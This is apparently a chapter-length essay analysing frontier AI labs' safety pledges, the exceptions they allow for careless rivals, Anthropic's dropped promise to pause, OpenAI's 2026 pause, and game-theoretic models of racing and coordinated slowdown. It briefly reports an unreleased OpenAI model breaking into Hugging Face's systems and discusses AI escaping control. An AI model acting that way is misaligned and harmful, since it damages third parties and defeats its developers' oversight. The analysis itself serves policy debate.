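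*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. In 2023, Anthropic allowed one exception for rivals, which did not cover ordinary competition. If somebody like a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. In a footnote about how it would set the levels, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a danger, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", because that would lead to a race to the bottom.

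### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic gave up that position about a year later. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, had a much broader exception, which also appears in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become overall and press the American government to act. On the first page of the 2025 document, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only that page would have thought the promise much firmer than it was.

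OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, in a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability opens a new route. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision.

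Google DeepMind likewise warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind these exceptions holds for some dangers but not others. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's chatbot, a second chatbot with the same instructions adds little danger. But each AI that might escape its makers' control is a separate danger. Suppose every badly protected AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Two create a risk of 19%, so the second adds nearly as much danger as the first, and five create a risk of 41%. OpenAI's rule would forbid it to relax its safeguards in a case like this, if it calculated the risk honestly. Anthropic assumed in its footnote that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

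If every lab adopted OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the other developer, none could use a rival's carelessness as an excuse to match it, and the step-by-step decline that Bostrom feared would stop. But one developer without such a rule can set a very low standard, and OpenAI then has to be only a little safer.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and withdrew the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also done less than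 it had hoped, and some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

Its main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world might end up less safe. This is the standard defence against calls for a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

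The defence depends on how much a lab helps the world by staying in front. Anthropic has some evidence that it influences others. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven companies that followed it. But those companies may also copy Anthropic's retreat from its promise, as Williams and Freund fear. A pause would also remove Anthropic's own models as a source of danger for as long as it lasted, and in the 2013 race model it would usually give the remaining labs less reason to hurry. So a pause would not obviously make the world less safe, even if every rival were more careless than Anthropic. It would be most likely to do so if it were long and the rival who took the lead were much more careless.

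Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it into expensive safeguards or a pause. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and then used the exception for rivals, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, and that a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead will not get the same reaction.

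Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The first point is correct, but the second fits the policy from October 2024 onwards much better than the original. In the original, the only exception Anthropic mentioned was an extreme emergency, and it said that other companies' dangerous models were no excuse.

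In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and a list of public safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. It kept its existing safeguards. It also made some promises that depend on its competitors. These apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level is taking strong precautions, it promises to delay until its own are at least as good.

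The promise about a lead is well designed, because a lab that is clearly ahead can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead. But labs keep their best systems private for a time, so clear evidence that nobody is close will be rare. The promise to match careful competitors lapses if one competitor is careless, or too secretive to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This wording allows Anthropic to pause when that is the right thing to do, but doesn't oblige it to.

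### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for anyone else. It had decided that its forthcoming system Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares models for release by rewarding good performance. It kept its largest planned training run of that general type on hold. Much of its research on Astra and on cyberattacks was also to stay paused until it met a tougher security standard.

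OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that a lab in a close race can stop on its own. OpenAI did not make the pause depend on what Anthropic or Google did, and the pause did not ruin the company. By November a version of Astra was among the highest-ranked models in the world. But the pause was short and partial, and OpenAI had selfish reasons for it, since a company whose AI breaks into other companies can expect lawsuits and worried customers. Those reasons would be weaker for a danger that had not yet hurt anybody.

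In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it was still rewriting the framework when Astra may have reached that level, so the pause partly made up for the unfinished rules. Axios reports that most of the existing document dated back to 2023.

### Which promises survive competition

The promises that labs have kept were mostly ones that did not threaten their place among the leaders. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, says they came at a reasonable cost, and kept them when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's two-week stop did not threaten its position either. An open-ended pause could make a company fall behind, and Anthropic withdrew that promise before facing the situation it was worried about. Its record therefore shows that one lab expected the pressure to be too great, but not that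 a lab would break such a promise under pressure.

A limited promise might have lasted longer. For example, Anthropic could have promised to stop for three months whenever a model reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. It would then have known its maximum loss in advance, and three months is enough to fix some faults and to warn governments. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending or staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

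Another weakness of promises that depend on a threshold is that the lab can move it. In 2025 Anthropic promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. In 2026 it replaced this with a much higher threshold, based on AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. In July it clarified that the speed-up would not count if AI was only making up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable, and a model that could replace all its researchers would also meet it. Even so, a threshold that rises as models approach it gives little protection. It would give more if somebody other than the lab decided when a model had reached it.

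Labs will probably keep the exceptions for careless rivals however intense competition becomes, because the exceptions require less of them as it gets worse. That makes the exceptions honest, but not necessarily effective. OpenAI's version has some value because it sets a minimum and requires OpenAI to tell the public when it uses the exception.

The stop-and-assist clause has lasted longest, more than eight years, perhaps because OpenAI alone decides when it applies. It covers a race in which a careful rival is ahead. Anthropic's current promises to delay cover races in which Anthropic is ahead or all its competitors are careful. None of these promises covers the kind of race people fear most, a close one in which at least one lab is careless. Anthropic's original promise to pause did cover it, but Anthropic decided that the sacrifice was too great to make alone. Anthropic would prefer that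 outside bodies judge the safety of every leading developer, so that a lab that stops can expect its rivals to face the same demands.

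## Whether a safety-minded lab should race

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that a careful lab does more good near the front of the race than by stopping. The company has relied on this argument from the start, so if the argument is wrong, Anthropic should not have joined the race, whatever it later promised. The argument defends safety-motivated racing, which means building frontier AI (AI about as capable as any that exists) quickly, in the belief that a less careful developer would otherwise lead.

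### Anthropic's bet

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, led by Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now its president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with former employees, reports that the founders left mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought those leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

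Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train the values of its AI, Claude. In it, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "peculiar" because Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. They describe this as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Selling Claude is part of the plan because the income pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over government policy and the rest of the industry.

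The bet starts from the argument that AI development is inevitable. Karpf (2026) responds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He may well be right about what governments could do. But a small group deciding whether to start a lab in 2021 only had to consider what Google and OpenAI would do if it stayed out, and both would obviously have carried on. That is enough to support the inevitability premise for the group's decision, but it doesn't justify a lab opposing rules that would slow everybody down.

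### Learning from frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained how building bigger AI would make AI safer, which Brockman's 2018 plan had not done. The company argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, so nobody could study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods also need a large model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, and small models do this badly. Researchers have to see how a method changes as models grow, because one that works on this year's model may fail on next year's. Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only people who worked with them could prove it.

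Anthropic divided its plan according to how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, what Anthropic does matters much less. If it is hard but possible, the company's research could make the difference between catastrophe and success. If it is impossible, Anthropic's task is to collect evidence that safety methods fail and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. The company said it should act as though the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise, because an impossible problem might look easy until very powerful AI existed.

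This is a better answer to Yudkowsky than Brockman had, because it allows for a world in which nobody should build advanced AI. But it would be very hard to carry out, because Anthropic would have to recognise the worst case, whose signs it admits may be sudden and hard to spot, and then announce that its main business should end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeats that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He makes the promise in a parenthesis and does not say what evidence would persuade him.

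Studying frontier models is also different from building them. A researcher can test another company's model from outside or take a job at an existing lab. Anthropic could reply that in 2021 outsiders had little access to the best models, and that a tester does not decide how a company trains its next model. Both points were strong at the time, but the first is weaker now that Anthropic has outside evaluators working alongside its staff.

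Amodei has weakened the research argument further, probably without meaning to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains why he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone much, he argues, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and a lab that wants to learn about alignment has less reason to build a stronger model than it had in 2023. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, although he still considers a halt neither possible nor desirable.

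### The "race to the top"

Amodei's other main argument, which he calls a "race to the top", is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. It publishes safety methods that others can use, and it attracts staff and customers who care about safety, so competitors have to match it. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

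Labs plausibly do copy a rival's safety policy when it helps them hire. After Anthropic released its first scaling policy, eleven other companies produced similar documents. But such a document costs little to produce, and restraints that lose a company money have spread less well. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its rivals accepted them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI, and that all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

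Amodei admits to "a real tension" in his strategy. A company has more influence on the others when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record still supports the strategy overall.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked on X why anyone should trust Anthropic. He was unhappy that the company had secretly sent American lawmakers draft legislation, which somebody then leaked. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei replied by describing the race to the top. That was a poor answer, because a leading company can raise the others' standards only if it behaves well itself, and Calvin doubted that Anthropic did.

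### The resemblance to OpenAI's founding case

Altman and OpenAI made much of this argument earlier. In 2015 Altman told Musk that somebody would build AI anyway and that it should be somebody other than Google. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough, and when it announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it said it would need billions of dollars. Anthropic has made each of these arguments about itself, and OpenAI was among the companies it wanted to improve on.

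OpenAI's founders wrote mostly about who would control AGI, whereas Anthropic has always given at least as much attention to whether anyone could control it. Anthropic also had a research programme on that problem. Altman's first email to Musk was about building AI before Google did, while Amodei says explicitly that the "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

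Even so, Anthropic's resemblance to OpenAI should worry anyone tempted by the argument that a safety-minded lab should race. Amodei and his colleagues worked at a lab founded to be more careful than Google, and left within six years because they had lost faith in its leaders. They could conclude that the idea was sound but the wrong people were in charge, though the founders of a third lab could later say the same of Anthropic.

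### A test for entering the race

A lab that might enter the race needs to compare the world in which it stays out with the world in which it competes and may lose. Many defences of racing compare only the two possible winners. Take one rival and one newcomer, and let

- a = the chance of survival if the rival runs alone
- p = the newcomer's chance of winning if it enters
- n = the chance of survival if the newcomer wins
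- r = the chance of survival if the rival wins after a race
- w = the worth of the rival's future, counting the newcomer's as 1

Staying out is worth a × w, and entering is worth p × n + (1 − p) × r × w. The newcomer should enter only if the second figure is higher.

Suppose humanity has a 0.70 chance of surviving if the rival runs alone. A more careful newcomer would have a 0.4 chance of winning, and humanity's chance of survival would be 0.75 if it did. But the competition would make the rival hurry and take less care, lowering the chance of survival to 0.60 if the rival won. The table shows the result for these numbers and three variations.

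| Rival's future (w) | Rival's survival chance after entry (r) | Staying out | Entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

In the first row, the newcomer is the safer lab, but its entry still makes extinction more likely. Entry raises the chance of survival by five percentage points in the 40% of cases where the newcomer wins, and lowers it by ten points in the other 60%. With these numbers, entry reduces the risk only if r, the chance of survival if the rival wins, stays above about 0.67. The third row shows Amodei's hope that a careful competitor makes the rival safer, in which case entry is clearly right. So the dispute about racing is largely about whether entry raises or lowers r, and much less about whether Anthropic's staff are careful.

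The last row is more troubling, because a newcomer that thinks the rival's future is only half as good as its own should enter even though humanity's overall chance of survival drops from 70% to 66%. It should enter at any w below about 0.88. People who have no preference between the two companies would bear the extra danger and get nothing they value.

Anthropic faced a somewhat different choice in 2021, because OpenAI and Google were already racing. In the version of the 2013 race model where a second team raises the risk from zero to 50%, a third raises it only to 67%, so by that model joining the race did less harm than starting one would have. But Anthropic's founders also took some of OpenAI's most safety-conscious people with them, which may have made OpenAI less careful.

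The test favors entering if the careful lab keeps out a worse one. Suppose a reckless lab would otherwise have taken the careful lab's place, with a survival chance of 0.55 and the same effect on the rival. Staying out would then be worth 0.58 and entering 0.66. This applies only if the careful lab uses up money or talent that the reckless one needed. Anthropic's founding did not keep Musk from founding xAI two years later.

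### Authoritarian rivals

Amodei gives another reason not to stop: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the test, this means w is low. His concern is serious because a dictatorship with obedient AGI might last a very long time.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China goes on, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes so powerful that none of those matter, we should assume the Americans would still control it.

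His last question is the hardest for a defender of racing. More powerful AI makes losing the race worse, but it also makes it more dangerous for anyone to win. Suppose again that the rival's future is worth half as much as the newcomer's and that the newcomer has a 0.4 chance of winning, but that the race leaves both sides equally dangerous. Entry is then worthwhile only if the chance of survival stays above 0.50, whoever wins. Even a strong dislike of the rival therefore does not justify a race in which the winner will probably lose control of the AI.

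The argument about China also applies poorly to founding another American lab. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google. Pushing them to hurry might keep America ahead of China, but only indirectly, and it puts pressure on the developers that Anthropic hopes to make more careful.

### Every entrant thinks itself the careful one

Nobody founds a lab expecting it to be more reckless than the others. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI. Musk later founded xAI, which received a failing grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

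The more groups consider starting a safety-minded lab, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate how safe it would be and go ahead. Suppose five groups consider it, none would really be safer than the existing labs, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly believing that it would be. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. The groups that judge correctly and stay out can't prevent this, because it takes only one to enter. A group that is more confident than everyone else who has considered the idea should therefore doubt its own estimate.

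The reply is that some entrant may nevertheless be right, and that outsiders can check. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first in the index with a score of 2.66, a C+, and led in five of its six categories. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 0.7. These scores are decent evidence that Anthropic takes more precautions than the worst labs. They are weaker evidence about the chance of survival, because the reviewers relied on public data and what the companies told them, and nobody knows which precautions would control an AI cleverer than its makers.

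Amodei is optimistic on that last point, writing that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this without trying to argue for it. The complaint matters because the test depends on the chance of survival under a careful lab. If that chance is 0.95, replacing a careless leader could save the world. If Yudkowsky is right and it is close to zero, the newcomer can improve very little by winning, and making others hurry can only do harm.

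### Whether entry speeds up rivals

A cautious lab can hurry a rival even when it holds back its own product. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, to its own disadvantage, decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI still rushed out ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a product.

At the time, Anthropic also tried to limit its effect on the field. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It also said that it had begun to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Those limits made sense for a company just behind the leaders. Anthropic has since become one of the leaders, and Karpf points out that the head of the company is warning about a race to the bottom while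 his company is winning.

Defenders can reply that one rumour is weak evidence. Google had the same technology, and somebody would have released a popular chatbot before long. The people who complained in 2025 about OpenAI's shortened testing blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and did not mention Anthropic. Quite possibly, Anthropic made OpenAI hurry in 2022 but had little effect on it in 2025.

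### Whether labs spend their leads on caution

A careful lab can argue that it races now so that it can go slowly later, when care matters most. For this to work, the lab has to gain a lead, keep it, and then be willing to give it up by slowing down.

Suppose a lab races so hard that AGI arrives a year sooner, and the lab finishes six months ahead of everyone else. Even if it spends its whole lead on safety, the world has six months less to prepare than if the lab had never entered the race. The lab can answer that late months are worth more than early ones because there are powerful models to study, and Amodei's remark about bacteria supports this. Researchers might well learn more from six months with a nearly human AI than they did in all of 2021. I think this is the best reply to the objection, but it works only if the lab really stops to learn.

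The best evidence that Anthropic will hold back a model is that it did so with the first Claude in 2022. Amodei also says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. But the stakes in 2022 were much smaller than they are today, and the company wasn't publicly traded. No lab has yet let a rival overtake it by holding back a leading model purely because that model might one day be impossible to control. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 came after one of its models had already broken into another company.

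### Staff and investors

A lab that enters the race carefully may become careless by the time it leads. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak found the statement "awfully unpersuasive", partly because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to go faster, so a claim that they would resist needed a long justification.

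The incentives have grown since. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026, and Nolan's sources said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A participant in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, summarises a critic's charge that investors influence Anthropic's governance and that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than its safety rules do.

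In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was leaving. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is one person's account, but he had worked at both labs and had nothing obvious to gain by saying so.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so shareholders can't claim to be surprised if the company slows down. It is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The warning and the corporate structure protect directors who choose to be careful, but do nothing to make them choose it. OpenAI's capped-profit company had stricter rules on paper and lasted less than seven years.

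### "Someone else will do it"

Even if a safety-minded lab would lower the risk by joining the race, it might still be wrong to join. Suppose a mining company is about to blast rock above a village, with a 30% chance of burying it. A more careful engineer could take over the job and reduce the chance to 25%. Most villagers would want her to, and if the rock buried the village anyway, she could fairly say that somebody else would have done the blasting with less care.

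A new AI lab competes with the existing lab instead of replacing it, so the existing lab may speed up in response. "Someone else will do it" excuses the new lab only for what would have happened without it, not for any speedup it causes.

The consent of the people put at risk also matters. If a lab's entry raises everyone's chance of survival from 70% to 72%, the lab can reasonably assume that people would agree to it if asked, but not if entry lowers their chance to 66% and the gain depends on the founders' low opinion of a rival. Some people might accept the extra danger to avoid living under a tyrant, but that is their decision, and no lab has asked them. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

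Some people hold the stricter view that nobody should help to build something that might kill everyone, even to make it a little safer. This rule leaves labs no room to justify an exception. But if careful people follow it and careless ones do the work instead, everyone might be worse off. People who accept the strict view can still test other companies' models, do research on models already released, or campaign for laws. The case for joining a lab therefore has to show that joining is better than these alternatives, as well as better than doing nothing.

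Finally, each lab can use the others as an excuse to race. Anthropic points to OpenAI, Google and China, and each of them can point back. Even if the excuse is true each time, they could all have avoided the resulting race.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that such AI might escape human control or leave too much power in a few hands. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to resist what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power".

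More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Nate Soares, who thinks everyone will die no matter who builds superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon also signed, although he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories all saw how dangerous it is when a company persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". The statement does not propose a remedy, and people who disagree so widely could hardly have agreed on one.

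In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said the signatories were challenging a "disconnect" between the company's branding and its conduct. Behind this, Constantin lists the charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, gave up its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge is the most serious for a company that defends itself as Anthropic does. Fearing a technology is consistent with building it carefully, which is all the calculated bet requires. But telling the public that self-improving AI should proceed "very carefully, if at all", as Amodei wrote in September, is much harder to reconcile with selling shares on the strength of that technology. The charge about pledges is right in substance, but "quietly" is unfair to the February 2026 change, which Anthropic announced and explained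 at length. The word is a much better description of how Anthropic added an exception for careless rivals in a 2024 footnote.

"Not a safe AI company" can also mean two things. One is that Anthropic's work might end in catastrophe, which Anthropic agrees with and said in its prospectus. The other is that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, but the evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed, and the institute they lead had ranked Anthropic first for safety that summer. These positions are consistent, because the safest company in an industry can still be far too dangerous.

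Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company. In the first row of the table, the newcomer causes extinction 10% of the time and the rival 24%. If the newcomer's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the newcomer causes extinction 17.5% of the time and the rival 12%. The safer lab becomes the more likely cause of extinction because it is more likely to win, even though the total risk has fallen.

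Ten days after the statement appeared, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's reply to the company's critics. The spokesperson said Anthropic had wanted to prove that a careful developer can also make money and to get AI companies competing over safety, and that it still held to that vision. The reply repeats the strategy that the signatories reject and does not address their charges about investors or lobbying.

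### Evidence that would count for each side

Several facts that people cite in this dispute prove little. AI has not killed everyone, but both sides would expect people to still be alive at this stage. The apparent sincerity of Anthropic's leaders doesn't settle the dispute either, because OpenAI's founders also seemed sincere, and a sincere lab can still make its rivals hurry.

Rivals' conduct is more informative. Anthropic's case is stronger if other labs adopt a practice that slows them down or costs them money soon after Anthropic does, and people inside those labs say Anthropic was the reason. Its decision to admit outside evaluators may be a test. If OpenAI and Google give evaluators the same access, and delay a release when the evaluators object, the race to the top will have led them to adopt an expensive safety practice. The critics' case is stronger if a lab cuts its testing short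 or brings a release forward in response to an Anthropic model. Journalists and courts have uncovered such decisions before, usually a few years after they were made.

Anthropic could also support its case by holding back a finished model for safety reasons while it is ahead, and letting a competitor overtake it. Moving a threshold as its models approach that threshold would count against the company, and it has already replaced the one for AI that can do a junior researcher's work. To defend racing on research grounds, Anthropic would need to show that it made discoveries that required building a frontier model, and that other labs use them. If outsiders could have made the same discoveries with models already on sale, the research did not require another competitor in the race.

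Bad news about alignment would be the hardest evidence to interpret. If Anthropic found that its methods were failing on its strongest models and stopped, it would have kept its 2023 promise, and even many of its critics would have to admit that the bet had been worth something. If it carried on because OpenAI was close behind, the bet would have failed. Outsiders could more easily tell which had happened if Anthropic said in advance which results would make it stop.

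## Whether rivals could slow down together

A careful lab's best excuse for racing is that its rivals would carry on without it. That excuse fails if the rivals would slow down as long as it did too. In a joint slowdown, several developers or states agree to slow down and can check that the others comply, so each roughly keeps its place and all get more time for safety work. Whether labs could agree to this depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is.

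### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of building AGI first. If only one races, it builds AGI first. Each lab values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. These values correspond to an enmity of 0.8 in the 2013 race model.

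Suppose both labs think humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if both slow down, 80% if one races and 75% if both race. If both slow down, each lab's expected payoff is 0.90 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.54. Each cell of the table gives lab A's payoff and then lab B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.16, 0.80 |
| A races | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.45, 0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. If B slows, A gets 0.80 by racing and 0.54 by slowing. If B races, A gets 0.45 by racing and only 0.16 by slowing. So both race and get 0.45, although both would get 0.54 if they both slowed. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

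Now suppose the labs think racing is far more dangerous, with a 40% chance of survival if one races and 30% if both do.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.08, 0.40 |
| A races | 0.40, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.18 |

Racing against a slow rival now gives A only 0.40, so A prefers to slow down if B does. But if B races, A still does better by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to slow down as long as it can trust the other to do the same. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than about 42% likely to slow down.

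Only the labs' beliefs about the danger differ between the two tables. With an enmity of 0.8, the first game turns into the second once the labs think a single racer would leave humanity less than a 54% chance of survival. With an enmity of 0.2, they would prefer to slow together once that chance fell below 81%. A lab that agrees with Yudkowsky that any racer would kill everyone doesn't even need to trust its rival. If the rival races, everyone dies whatever the lab does, so it loses nothing by slowing down.

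Both labs have to believe in the danger, however. If B still thinks the first table is right, B will race. If A knows this, A will race too, even though it thinks the race has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe.

A can't learn what B believes just by asking, because each lab gains if the other slows down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself. In the second table, B slowing down raises A's payoff from 0.18 to 0.40 even if A races. So a lab has a reason to call for a slowdown in either game, and its rivals learn more about its beliefs from what it gives up than from such calls.

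### Early agreements

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to work out good practices and explain the technology to the public. OpenAI joined the following year. Members did not have to slow down or let anyone inspect their work. Even so, Brockman saw the partnership as a move in the competition for a good reputation, and thought Hassabis had created it to "steal OpenAI's thunder".

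In January 2017 researchers at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on 23 principles for AI. The one on races reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk all signed. This was closer to a joint slowdown than anything the Partnership did, since meeting a safety standard usually slows a lab down. But the signatories did not say what the standards were or who would check them. A lab that suspected its rival of cutting corners had no way to find out, and in an assurance game that uncertainty leads both sides to race.

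### The letter of July 2026

For years afterwards, the leading labs did little to turn such principles into an agreement. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

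On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence.

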